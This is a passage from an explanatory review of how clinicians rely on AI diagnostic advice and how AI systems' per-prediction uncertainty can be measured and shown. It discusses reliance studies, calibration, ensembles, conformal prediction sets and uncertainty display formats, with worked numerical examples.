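Clinicians may change their minds simply because they look at a case again. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians judged the cause of hoarseness from voice recordings and patient information. One to two weeks later, they reviewed their answers with an AI's assessment beside them. Their overall accuracy rose from 49.8 to 56.8 percent. It rose by 14.7 percentage points in cases where the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points in cases where it was wrong, which suggests that the AI influenced them. But all the clinicians had the AI's assessment when they reviewed their answers, so the study can't fully separate its effect from the effect of reconsidering the case. A comparison group that reviewed its answers without the AI would help separate the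 two.

The reference standard can also be wrong, in which case researchers may count good judgement as under-reliance. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested this with 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. When scored against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 to 65.3 percent with AI help. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis. The panel's labels are also uncertain, because its members often disagreed before they conferred. The students were not clinicians, but the problem applies to any study in which experts' opinions are the reference standard.

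### How much reliance, and on which cases

In the pneumonia example, clinicians accepted 16 wrong results and rejected 30 correct ones. By the usual definitions they relied on the AI both too much and too little, so a manager could not tell whether to encourage them to use it more or less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each answer is right in similar cases, but not which is right this time. This comparison avoids judging decisions by hindsight, because following a result that has a 90 percent chance of being right is a good decision even when the result turns out to be wrong.

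Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI. The clinicians in the example have a reliance level of 46 percent, because in 100 disagreements they switched to the AI's answer 30 times when it was right and 16 times when it was wrong.

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 disagreements involve sharp X-rays and 40 involve blurred ones. The AI is right in 45 of the sharp cases but only 15 of the blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp images and the clinician on blurred ones, and gets 45 + 25 = 70 right.

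| Way of deciding | Right answers in 100 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Always keep the clinician's answer | 40 |
| What the clinicians did | 54 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 |
| Follow the AI 46 times, in the best-chosen cases | 63 |
| Follow the AI on sharp images only | 70 |

The figure of 63 assumes that the ideal decision-maker has the same reliance level as the clinicians. It would make all 46 switches on sharp images, where the AI is right three times in four, and get an average of 34.5 right. Keeping the clinician's answer would add 3.5 right answers on the other 14 sharp images and 25 on the blurred ones.

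The clinicians fall 16 cases short of the best possible result. Guo and colleagues would attribute seven of those cases to reliance loss, which comes from following the AI 46 times instead of 60, and the other nine to discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To compare studies, they divide each loss by the most that clinicians and the AI together could gain over the better of the two alone. Here that maximum gain is 70 − 60 = 10, so the losses are 0.7 and 0.9.

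The two losses need different remedies. Telling these clinicians that the AI is right in 60 percent of disagreements might persuade them to follow it more often, which could reduce the reliance loss. Only information that differs from case to case, such as a warning that the AI does poorly on blurred images, would reduce the discrimination loss. Uncertainty measures for individual predictions are useful for the same reason.

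Discrimination loss can be much the larger of the two losses. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice, and found that most of the participants' loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made participants rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it somewhat more than the ideal, but this caused very little loss.

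None of the three experiments in the reanalysis was medical, and the method is harder to apply to real patients. Every scan is different, so an ideal decision-maker fitted to past cases can score unrealistically well by exploiting chance patterns. Guo and colleagues check for this by grouping similar cases. A hospital could choose a few groups in advance, such as sharp and blurred images. It should also decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, because the method can weight the two errors differently, and the best level of reliance depends on those weights.

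### Experiments in which clinicians relied too little

The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues had a switching rate of 10 percent and a holding-firm rate of 86 percent. They knew that the AI was about 80 percent accurate, and their own first answers were right 63 percent of the time. Answers near the middle of the scale were scored as wrong, so a dermatologist who raised their estimate of the chance of cancer from 20 to 55 percent for a malignant lesion would not have counted as switching. But the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, so it is unlikely that the scoring missed large shifts.

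Endoscopists were more willing to switch. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists judge 96 videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Their table of decisions gives a switching rate of 36 percent (86 of 240) and a holding-firm rate of 71 percent (50 of 70). The endoscopists were right in 69 percent of assessments without the AI and 74 percent with it, while the AI alone was right in 85 percent of the same assessments.

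Always following the AI would have raised the share of correct assessments by about 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues estimate a gain of around 16 percent, which overstates the benefit. Across 1,034 assessments, the endoscopists were wrong in 165 where the AI was right, but they were right in 55 where it was wrong, so the net gain would have been 110 assessments.

The four expert endoscopists switched to the AI's correct answer in 28 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for the others, but were about as likely to keep their own answer when the AI was wrong. Experience may have made them more reluctant to follow the AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes, though the second comparison includes only 18 cases from experts. Some changes were probably just second thoughts, since in 16 of the 122 changes the endoscopist abandoned an answer that matched the AI's.

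*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of under-reliance. 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference standard. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants, but seeing its results did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history improved it by 4 percent.

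The radiologists did respond to the AI. Their estimates moved closer to its estimates, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined the two sources with this formula:

log odds of the final estimate = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds of the radiologist's own estimate

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who weighed both sources correctly would have b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on their own estimate, equal to 1. For the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist's own estimate is 20 percent and the AI adds independent evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. The correct final estimate is 69 percent, but a radiologist with those weights would arrive at 34 percent.

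Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why it failed to help, because giving useful evidence too little weight is still better than ignoring it. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, if 10 percent of patients have a finding and the AI gives a probability of 30 percent, a radiologist may raise their own estimate. But if the AI is responding to a shadow the radiologist has already considered, this counts the shadow twice and makes the estimate too high. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

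As a result, the AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when it was unsure. The two effects cancelled out on average, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the AI made no difference and missed the cases in which it did harm.

### Experiments in which clinicians followed wrong results

Wrong advice strongly affected many physicians in the study by Gaube and colleagues. Each received wrong advice on two of the eight X-rays. Twenty-eight percent of radiologists and 42 percent of emergency and internal medicine physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times, while 28 percent of radiologists and 17 percent of the other physicians rejected the wrong advice both times. Averages can therefore hide large differences between individuals, although two cases are far too few to label anyone gullible.

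The participants did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some of their errors may have been unrelated to it. The same is true of the nurses and physicians tested by Choudhury and colleagues. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16 percent. The researchers counted missing answers as rejections, and without those the rejection rate is 13 percent. These acceptance and rejection rates are not switching or holding-firm rates, because nobody knows what the participants would have decided alone.

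Other experiments suggest that wrong advice does cause errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions. Correct AI advice raised their accuracy from 73.6 to 86.8 percent, but only 10 percent of them correctly disagreed when the advice was wrong.

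Timing may not fully explain why these studies differ from the dermatology experiment. The dermatologists had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, and people may defend a view they have just recorded. But the general practitioners also answered first and still followed wrong advice. They were judging skin lesions without a specialist's training, so expertise may matter as well. The evidence on timing is also unclear outside medicine. One of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's prediction at once and people who answered first, though the reanalysis casts some doubt on that conclusion.

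There is no general answer, then, to whether clinicians rely on AI too much or too little, so a hospital needs figures for its own staff and system. Evidence from other people is a particularly poor substitute because most of them were novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which tested novices.

### What vignette studies cannot show

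Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignette studies, in which clinicians make decisions about written or simulated cases or stored images. Researchers like this design because they know the right answer and can choose when the AI is wrong, but that control also makes the results hard to apply to a hospital ward.

The AI usually errs much more often in these studies than a hospital would tolerate. It was wrong in 5 of 24 cases for the dermatologists and in 11 of 21 for the nurses and physicians. Clinicians who see an error every few cases may stay alert, but they may stop checking if errors are rare, so a holding-firm rate from an experiment could be too high. It could also be too low, because a clinician who has learned that the software is poor might check it more carefully in practice than a volunteer does in an online study.

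Errors invented for a study may also differ from real ones. Küper and colleagues chose at random which cases their AI would get wrong, regardless of difficulty. A real system tends to fail on particular kinds of image, which may be the same ones clinicians find hard.

In a vignette experiment, clinicians can't examine the patient, order another test, call a colleague or wait an hour to see what happens. Choudhury and colleagues let participants only accept or reject the AI's advice, but they cite earlier research in which intensive care staff often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice or delayed acting on it. A wrong answer in a vignette also harms no patient, and no alarms interrupt the clinician. Most experiments are too short to show whether reliance changes over months of use, when clinicians may learn from patients' outcomes.

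The results still have some value despite these differences. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays in hospital, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. This suggests they took the task seriously. But the experiment measured agreement with a panel of experts, so we can't tell from it whether any patient would have fared better.

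*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies. Only 4 of the 26 on treatment decisions judged success by what happened to patients, and only 11 of the 140 focused on putting a system into use. About 86 percent of the 140 reported favourable results, but these often concerned test accuracy, speed or user satisfaction.

Records from daily practice capture real decisions, but they make it hard to tell whether the radiologist or the AI was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) looked at scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and checked later scans of patients for whom a radiologist had rejected the AI's warning. In 65.4 percent of these follow-up cases, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on the later scan, and in 30.8 percent both found one. But a clot on a later scan may have formed after the first scan. The comparison also leaves out patients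 who never had another scan, and they may well be the ones whose doctors were most certain that nothing was wrong.

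## Estimating how uncertain a single prediction is

To decide when to follow an AI system, clinicians need an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. Most models already provide one in their output scores, where 95 percent indicates less uncertainty than 60 percent. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* calls it a common misconception that ordinary neural networks cannot estimate uncertainty, and recommends using their plain scores as the baseline for judging more demanding methods. But these scores are often too high or too low, and they don't account for how little data the model may have had on similar patients.

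### Reading a reliability table

In a well-calibrated model, about 80 of every 100 patients with a score of 80 percent have the disease. Researchers check calibration by grouping past patients by score and counting how many in each group had the disease. The table shows these counts for an invented pneumonia model, with 100 patients in each group.

| Model's score | Patients who had pneumonia, out of 100 | Score after recalibration |
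|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10% |
| 20% | 22 | 22% |
| 50% | 40 | 41% |
| 80% | 62 | 62% |
| 95% | 81 | 81% |

Of the 100 patients with a score of 80 percent, 62 had pneumonia, so the score overstates their risk by 18 percentage points. Low scores understate the risk: 10 of the patients with a score of 5 percent had pneumonia. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that scores are typically too extreme in this way when a model is too complex for the amount of data and has picked up random noise.

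The average gap between score and frequency is called the expected calibration error. Here it is (5 + 2 + 10 + 18 + 14) ÷ 5 = 9.8 percentage points, which papers usually write as 0.098. Each frequency is only an estimate. In a group of 100 patients, a frequency of 62 percent has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. A hospital where 5 percent of breathless patients have pneumonia would need data on about 4,000 of them.

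A model with a good AUROC can still be poorly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million UK patients. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20 percent, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice as many as the 110 selected by the well-calibrated QRISK2.

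Many developers never check their model's calibration. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found a calibration measure in only 19. Among those, the median calibration error was 0.08 on the developers' own test images and 0.17 on images that differed from them, such as those from another manufacturer's scanner.

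### Correcting the scores

Recalibration replaces each score with one that fits the observed frequencies better, without retraining the model. The developer takes patients whom the model has not seen in training and fits a formula such as this one:

log odds of the new score = a + b × log odds of the old score

For the table above, a is −0.38 and b is 0.63. A score of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, or log odds of 1.39. The formula gives new log odds of −0.38 + 0.63 × 1.39, or about 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62 percent. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

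For neural networks, the usual version is temperature scaling, which leaves out a and adjusts only b. According to the fetal ultrasound review, it reduced calibration error by a median of 56 percent. But in a yes-or-no prediction, it can't change a score of 50 percent, because the log odds are zero and stay zero whatever the value of b. In the table, only 40 of the 100 patients with that score were ill, so temperature scaling would leave that error uncorrected.

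Sometimes the cause of the error is easy to find. *Multi-Channel Postoperative MRI and Deep Transfer Learning to Distinguish Glioblastoma Recurrence* describes a model that estimates whether a brain tumour has come back. In a group of patients whose scores averaged 0.33, 75 percent had a recurrence. The developers had given the more common outcome less weight in training and had deliberately pulled all scores towards 0.5. These choices will distort the next patient's score in the same way, so recalibration is a sound remedy.

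A model's scores also become less accurate when the disease becomes more or less common. Suppose a model is well calibrated in the first hospital of the earlier pneumonia example, where 20 percent of breathless patients have pneumonia, and then moves to the second, where 5 percent do. If pneumonia and the other causes of breathlessness look the same in both hospitals, each patient's true odds in the second are 21 percent of the odds the model gives. A patient there with a score of 50 percent has a 17 percent chance of pneumonia.

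Researchers disagree about how quickly to recalibrate. Van Calster and colleagues advise considering an update whenever a test on new patients shows poor calibration. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, recommend finding the cause first. They imagine a cancer model from Hospital A that gives wrong risks in Hospital B because the two hospitals grade tumours differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the original model will soon give correct risks there, and recalibrating it would make them wrong.

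A real example is a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk in groups of patients other than the one it was developed on. Its developers had used data from a trial that asked every participant about family history, whereas ordinary clinics tend to record only striking cases, such as a close relative who had aggressive cancer when young. A recorded family history therefore indicated a higher risk in a clinic than in the trial. Anyone who knows this can take the difference into account in other clinics without collecting new data.

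Swaminathan and colleagues concede that finding the cause takes expertise and data that may not be available. A hospital that can't find it may still do better with recalibrated scores than with scores it knows to be wrong, as long as it rechecks them when its tests, record-keeping or referrals change. If staff use the score for a single decision, accuracy matters most near the threshold for that decision. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) proposes methods that prioritize this range.

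Recalibration treats all patients with the same score alike. It can show that 62 percent of them are ill, but not which patients' scores are based on very little data.

### Asking several models instead of one

One way to find those patients is to build the model several times and see whether the answer changes. For a deep ensemble, developers train perhaps five or ten neural networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread is the measure of doubt. Here are two invented patients:

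| | Estimates from five networks | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 58%, 59%, 60%, 61%, 62% | 60% | 1.4 points |
| Patient B | 25%, 45%, 60%, 80%, 90% | 60% | 23 points |

A screen that displayed only the average would show 60 percent for both patients. For Patient A, all five networks give nearly the same answer, so the uncertainty seems to come from the patient's findings. For Patient B, the answer depends heavily on which network the hospital uses.

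Researchers often try to separate the two kinds of doubt with entropy, which is 0 when a probability is 0 or 100 percent and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50 percent:

entropy of p = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

model uncertainty = entropy of the average estimate − average entropy of the separate estimates

The average estimate for both patients is 60 percent, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Patient A's separate estimates also have an average entropy of 0.97 bits, so almost nothing is left over as model uncertainty. Patient B's separate estimates have an average entropy of 0.79 bits, which leaves 0.18 bits of model uncertainty. This remainder is called mutual information.

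*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* concludes that no current method can reliably separate case uncertainty from model uncertainty in classification. Estimates of the two tend to rise and fall together, and high case uncertainty can hide model uncertainty. Although the distinction makes sense in principle, a hospital should therefore not rely on these separate estimates to decide whether a patient needs another test or an expert's opinion.

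An ensemble needs a separate training run for each network, whereas Monte Carlo dropout gets several answers from a network trained once. Each time the network runs, the software switches off a random selection of its internal units, so the output changes slightly. Developers commonly run it 50 times and measure the spread of the outputs. Many networks already use dropout during training and so need no retraining. But the repeated runs make each prediction slower. If one run takes 60 to 70 milliseconds, 50 runs take three or four seconds, which is acceptable for a single scan but may be too slow for continuous heart monitoring.

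Both methods are rough versions of a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each of its internal weights. A Bayesian network works with many possible sets of weights, and those that fit the training data better count for more:

probability of a diagnosis = sum over all sets of weights of (probability of the diagnosis with those weights × probability of those weights given the training data)

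Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a large network. Variational inference approximates it by giving each weight a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, but training can be unstable, and Kompa and colleagues warn that the method is known to underestimate the range of plausible weights. A more accurate approach draws thousands of complete sets of weights at random, in proportion to how well they fit the data, but it is practical only for small networks. The biosignal review describes it as well suited to heart and brain recordings, where networks are often small and a better estimate may justify a delay of hours.

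A narrow spread doesn't prove that an answer is right. If the training data contain the same wrong label again and again, every network will learn it.

### How well the spread picks out errors

A useful measure of uncertainty should be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* (MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that predict side effects, survival and tumour control after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. The more certain predictions were generally more accurate, both with ensembles of ten networks and with dropout. For swallowing problems, accuracy was about 80 percent across all patients and over 90 percent in the half with the most certain predictions.

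MacRae and colleagues also tried test-time augmentation, which runs one network on many slightly altered copies of the same input, such as rotated images. It lowered the AUROC for swallowing problems from 0.88 to 0.80. They think the alterations partly caused the drop. Adding random noise is realistic for a CT scan, less realistic for a map of radiation doses, and makes no sense for a patient's clinical details.

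Mutual information was the least stable measure. Model uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow, so MacRae and colleagues retrained the models on data from increasing numbers of patients. The spread and the mutual information fell in only one of the four models, and only with the ensemble.

Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results for ensembles in *Beyond Accuracy*. They compared six methods on more than 242,000 photographs of the retina, covering glaucoma, macular degeneration and diabetic eye disease. In one test, they ranked the images by certainty and kept as many as they could while limiting errors to 5 percent of the kept predictions. For glaucoma, ranking by one network's plain scores kept 43.7 percent of images, test-time augmentation kept 60.8 percent, and the spread of an ensemble kept only 17.5 percent. The ensemble's spread ranked errors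 worse than the plain score did in all nine combinations of disease and model.

How the ensembles were built probably explains part of the conflict with MacRae and colleagues. Only the last layer of each network was retrained, so all five members relied on the same image features. If those features miss a small bleed, all five outputs will be wrong. The result is therefore a reason for caution about ensembles built this way, more than about ensembles in general.

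No method was best for all three diseases. Test-time augmentation did well for macular degeneration, where it raised the share of images kept from 4.7 to 57.3 percent. For diabetic eye disease, it ranked errors less well than the plain score did, and no method could keep more than 6 percent of images at the same error rate. A training method designed to improve calibration made it worse for all three diseases. A supplier's evidence that a method works for one disease is therefore weak evidence that it works for another, even with the same type of image.

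### Detecting patients unlike the training data

A network can give an extreme score to a patient unlike any in its training data. It learns a boundary between ill and healthy patients, and its scores become more extreme further from that boundary, even where there were no training patients. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a patient is unlike those in the training data.

The simplest check for whether a patient is unlike the training data uses the spread of an ensemble's predictions, which should widen for unfamiliar patients. Other checks measure distance from the training data directly. Kompa and colleagues cite the classic example of linear regression, where the range around a prediction widens with the squared distance between the new patient and the average training patient. For images, *Position Paper* (Fan, 2025) describes using reconstruction error. Developers train a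 second network to compress and rebuild familiar images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike those it learned from.

The developer then has to choose a limit above which an image triggers a warning. If 5 percent of familiar images exceed it, one in 20 ordinary patients will get a false warning. A higher limit reduces false warnings but misses more unfamiliar patients.

*UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on medical imaging, tests such a check by measuring how well the uncertainty score separates corrupted and altered X-rays from normal ones. This test is convenient but perhaps easy. An X-ray from a new machine may look almost normal to a person and still cause the model to make errors, so a hospital should also ask for results on images from other sites.

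An unfamiliar patient may still get a correct prediction, and many errors occur in patients who look typical. The check also works on one patient at a time, so it can't detect that a disease has become more or less common. Even if every patient in the second hospital resembles one from the first, the scores will still be much too high.

### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any model that outputs scores, even badly calibrated ones. For example, a hospital that wants the list to miss the true diagnosis in at most 10 percent of breathless patients could calibrate the method on 99 past patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training.

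1. For each of the 99, the hospital takes the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. The result is the nonconformity score. If a patient had heart failure and the model gave heart failure 0.70, the score is 0.30.
2. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose this is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a nonconformity score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

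If the model gives a new patient a probability of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure, 0.10 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and 0.05 for anything else, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If pneumonia had a probability of 0.90, the set would contain only pneumonia. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the set would contain all four.

The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new patient could just as well have been any of the 99 and the order in which they arrived carries no information. The nonconformity score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among all the patients. It falls within the limit if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 percent. In general, for n calibration cases and an error rate α:

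position of the threshold = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

probability that the set contains the true diagnosis ≥ 1 − α

Nothing in this argument requires a good model. A poor one will reach 90 percent too, but with longer lists.

With only eight calibration cases, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so every list must contain every diagnosis. With 99 cases, the long-run share of lists that contain the correct diagnosis still depends on which cases were chosen, but it will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90 percent. With 999 cases, it will typically be within about 1 point.

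In *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026) had 27 lung cancer patients, too few to set any aside for calibration. Instead, they left out each patient in turn and calibrated on the others. With a target of 80 percent, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 78 and 82 percent of patients in two analyses. Both results are close to the target, but with 27 patients the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

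Another difficulty with small samples is that the sets depend on which patients happen to be in the calibration group. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, repeated the random split 15 times on data about coronary artery disease and combined the results in three ways, with a target of 90 percent. They tested the sets on 60 patients:

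| Rule for keeping an answer | Sets containing the true answer | Sets with only one answer |
|---|---|---|
| It appears in any of the 15 sets | 100% | 48% |
| It appears in most of them | 97% | 68% |
| It appears in all of them | 87% | 95% |

The question was whether the patient had the disease, so a set containing both answers amounts to "don't know". Smaller sets are more useful but leave out the correct answer more often.

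Developers can also change the nonconformity score. The simple rule above produces an empty list when no diagnosis reaches the threshold, and Yaseen and colleagues treated empty lists as containing both answers. Adaptive prediction sets avoid most empty lists by adding diagnoses, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold. A regularized version penalizes long lists.

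### Why the guarantee is only an average

The 90 percent guarantee applies to all patients together. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients belong to one group and 100 to another, and that the sets contain the true diagnosis for 92 percent of the larger group and 72 percent of the smaller one. The sets are then correct for 828 patients in the larger group and 72 in the smaller one, or 900 in total. This meets the guarantee even though the sets miss the true diagnosis for 28 percent of patients in the smaller group.

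Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, write that if a particular patient's 95 percent set contains diseases B and D, the disease is B or D with 95 percent probability. That claim is too strong because, as Kompa and colleagues explain, a guarantee for each individual patient is impossible in general without further assumptions. A hospital can calibrate separately for groups it names in advance, such as patients over 80, but it needs enough calibration cases from every group.

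The guarantee also covers only whether the true diagnosis is on the list, not whether the other entries make sense. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 438 small images of cells from cervical smears taken in rural Kenya. Four experts labelled each image as normal, low-grade change, high-grade change or artefact. The researchers then built lists with three networks and three conformal methods.

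With a target of 95 percent, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89 to 98 percent of images. But on average, 18 to 37 percent of the labels in a set were ones that none of the four experts had chosen. Across the targets tested, only about a third of images had a set that exactly matched the labels the experts had chosen.

Exact agreement is a harsh test, because the experts often disagreed and a fifth expert might have chosen one of the extra labels. Conformal prediction also wasn't designed to reproduce a panel's disagreements. But a clinician who sees "normal or high-grade" will reasonably assume that both are real possibilities, and the study gives good reason to doubt that. Whether such lists improve clinicians' decisions is a separate question that depends on how people use them.

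Hagos and colleagues also tested the networks on images of bone marrow, which were not in the training data. The sets should have grown larger, but only one of the three networks produced larger sets. A small set is therefore no evidence that the patient resembles the training data.

### When the patients or the equipment change

Conformal prediction can fall well short of its target when a model is used on data from a new source. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) tested models that sort diabetic eye disease into five grades. The models were trained and calibrated on retinal photographs from one Indian collection. For each new image, conformal prediction gave a set of possible grades, with the target that 90 percent of the sets would contain the true grade. The sets met this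 target on new images from the same collection, but they contained the true grade for only 63 to 86 percent of images from two other collections, one from India and one called Messidor-2.

The worst results were for severe disease, which made up about 5 percent of the training images but 18 percent of the second Indian collection. With one network and the simplest conformal method, the sets contained the true grade for 30 percent of these patients. Clinicians would have had little warning, because in the same test the average set grew only from 1.2 to 1.4 grades while overall coverage fell from 91 to 66 percent.

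Hasan and colleagues had some success with a method that allows only neighbouring grades, so a list can't contain mild and severe disease without moderate disease. For the same network, the method made the lists longer and raised coverage of severe disease to 71 percent, which is still far below 90 percent.

Jebeli and colleagues got much better results in their retinal comparison, where sets with a 90 percent target achieved 86 to 95 percent coverage. But they drew their calibration images at random from the same pool as the test images. The two studies suggest that a hospital should calibrate on its own recent patients rather than accept a threshold the supplier calculated elsewhere. Jebeli and colleagues did not assess the size of the sets, so their result doesn't show that the sets would be useful.

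The other methods have weaknesses of their own when conditions change:

| Method | Where it fits best | How it fails after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | A model whose scores are consistently too high or too low | The correction goes out of date without any sign on the screen |
| Deep ensemble | A developer who can train several full networks and expects unfamiliar patients | All the networks may give the same wrong answer |
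| Monte Carlo dropout | An existing network that already uses dropout | The spread is often too small |
| Bayesian neural network | Small networks, where a slower answer is acceptable | A poor approximation can make predictions look too certain |
| Out-of-distribution check | Hospitals with varied scanners or patient groups | It misses subtle changes and changes in how common a disease is |
| Conformal prediction | A choice between several diagnoses, with recent local cases for calibration | Sets miss the true diagnosis more often but may stay short |

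Among methods that measure spread, full ensembles have the best record under dataset shift. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a large evaluation in which they consistently outperformed the alternatives, and notes that dropout tends to underestimate model uncertainty. The biosignal review reports similar findings for heart rhythms and breathing sounds.

A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't build an ensemble or a Bayesian network, because it has no access to the model's internals. If the product shows a probability for every possible diagnosis, the hospital can still recalibrate those probabilities or build prediction sets, since both methods require only the probabilities and the patients' true diagnoses. It can do neither if the product shows only an alert or a coloured box. Hospitals should therefore ask for the full set of probabilities before they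 sign a contract.

Researchers have adapted conformal prediction to changing conditions, but each adaptation has its own requirements. One version gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new ones. It requires a good estimate of how much more or less common each type of patient has become, and it assumes that patients with the same findings still have the same chance of disease. Another version adjusts the threshold as patients' outcomes become known, listing more diagnoses after a run of misses. That is feasible for pneumonia, where the diagnosis may be clear within days, but for a model that predicts survival two years after radiotherapy, each correction would be delayed by two years.

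## Choosing how to display uncertainty to clinicians

An estimate of uncertainty is useful only if clinicians understand it and act on it. Software can present the same estimate as a percentage, a range, a list of diagnoses or a coloured patch on a scan, and experiments show that the choice of format can change people's decisions.

The table shows seven ways to display the model's result for the breathless patient in the prediction sets example. The model gave pneumonia a probability of 55 percent, heart failure 30 percent, COPD 10 percent and anything else 5 percent. The figures for the range and the similar patients are invented.

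| Format | What the clinician sees | What it conveys | How a clinician may misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Pneumonia: 55% | The chance of one diagnosis | As the system's overall accuracy |
| Natural frequency | Of 100 patients with this result, 55 had pneumonia | The same chance, and the group it refers to | As a count of real patients when it is only the model's estimate |
| Category | Pneumonia: moderate confidence | A rough level of confidence | "Moderate" means different things to different readers |
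| Range or distribution plot | Pneumonia: 40–70% | How far the estimate might shift with a different model | As firm limits |
| Prediction set | Pneumonia or heart failure | Which diagnoses are still open | As two equally likely diagnoses |
| Marked image region | A coloured box on the right lung | Where the model found something | As proof that the finding is real |
| Record on similar cases | Right in 31 of 50 similar patients | How reliable the system has been for such patients | As this patient's chance of pneumonia |

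### Percentages and frequencies

A well-calibrated percentage is the easiest format to act on. A doctor who gives antibiotics when the chance of pneumonia is above 40 percent can compare the model's percentage with that threshold. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works only if the doctor knows nothing relevant that the model doesn't. A doctor who has just learned that the patient choked on food yesterday should adjust the model's figure, but the display doesn't show by how much.

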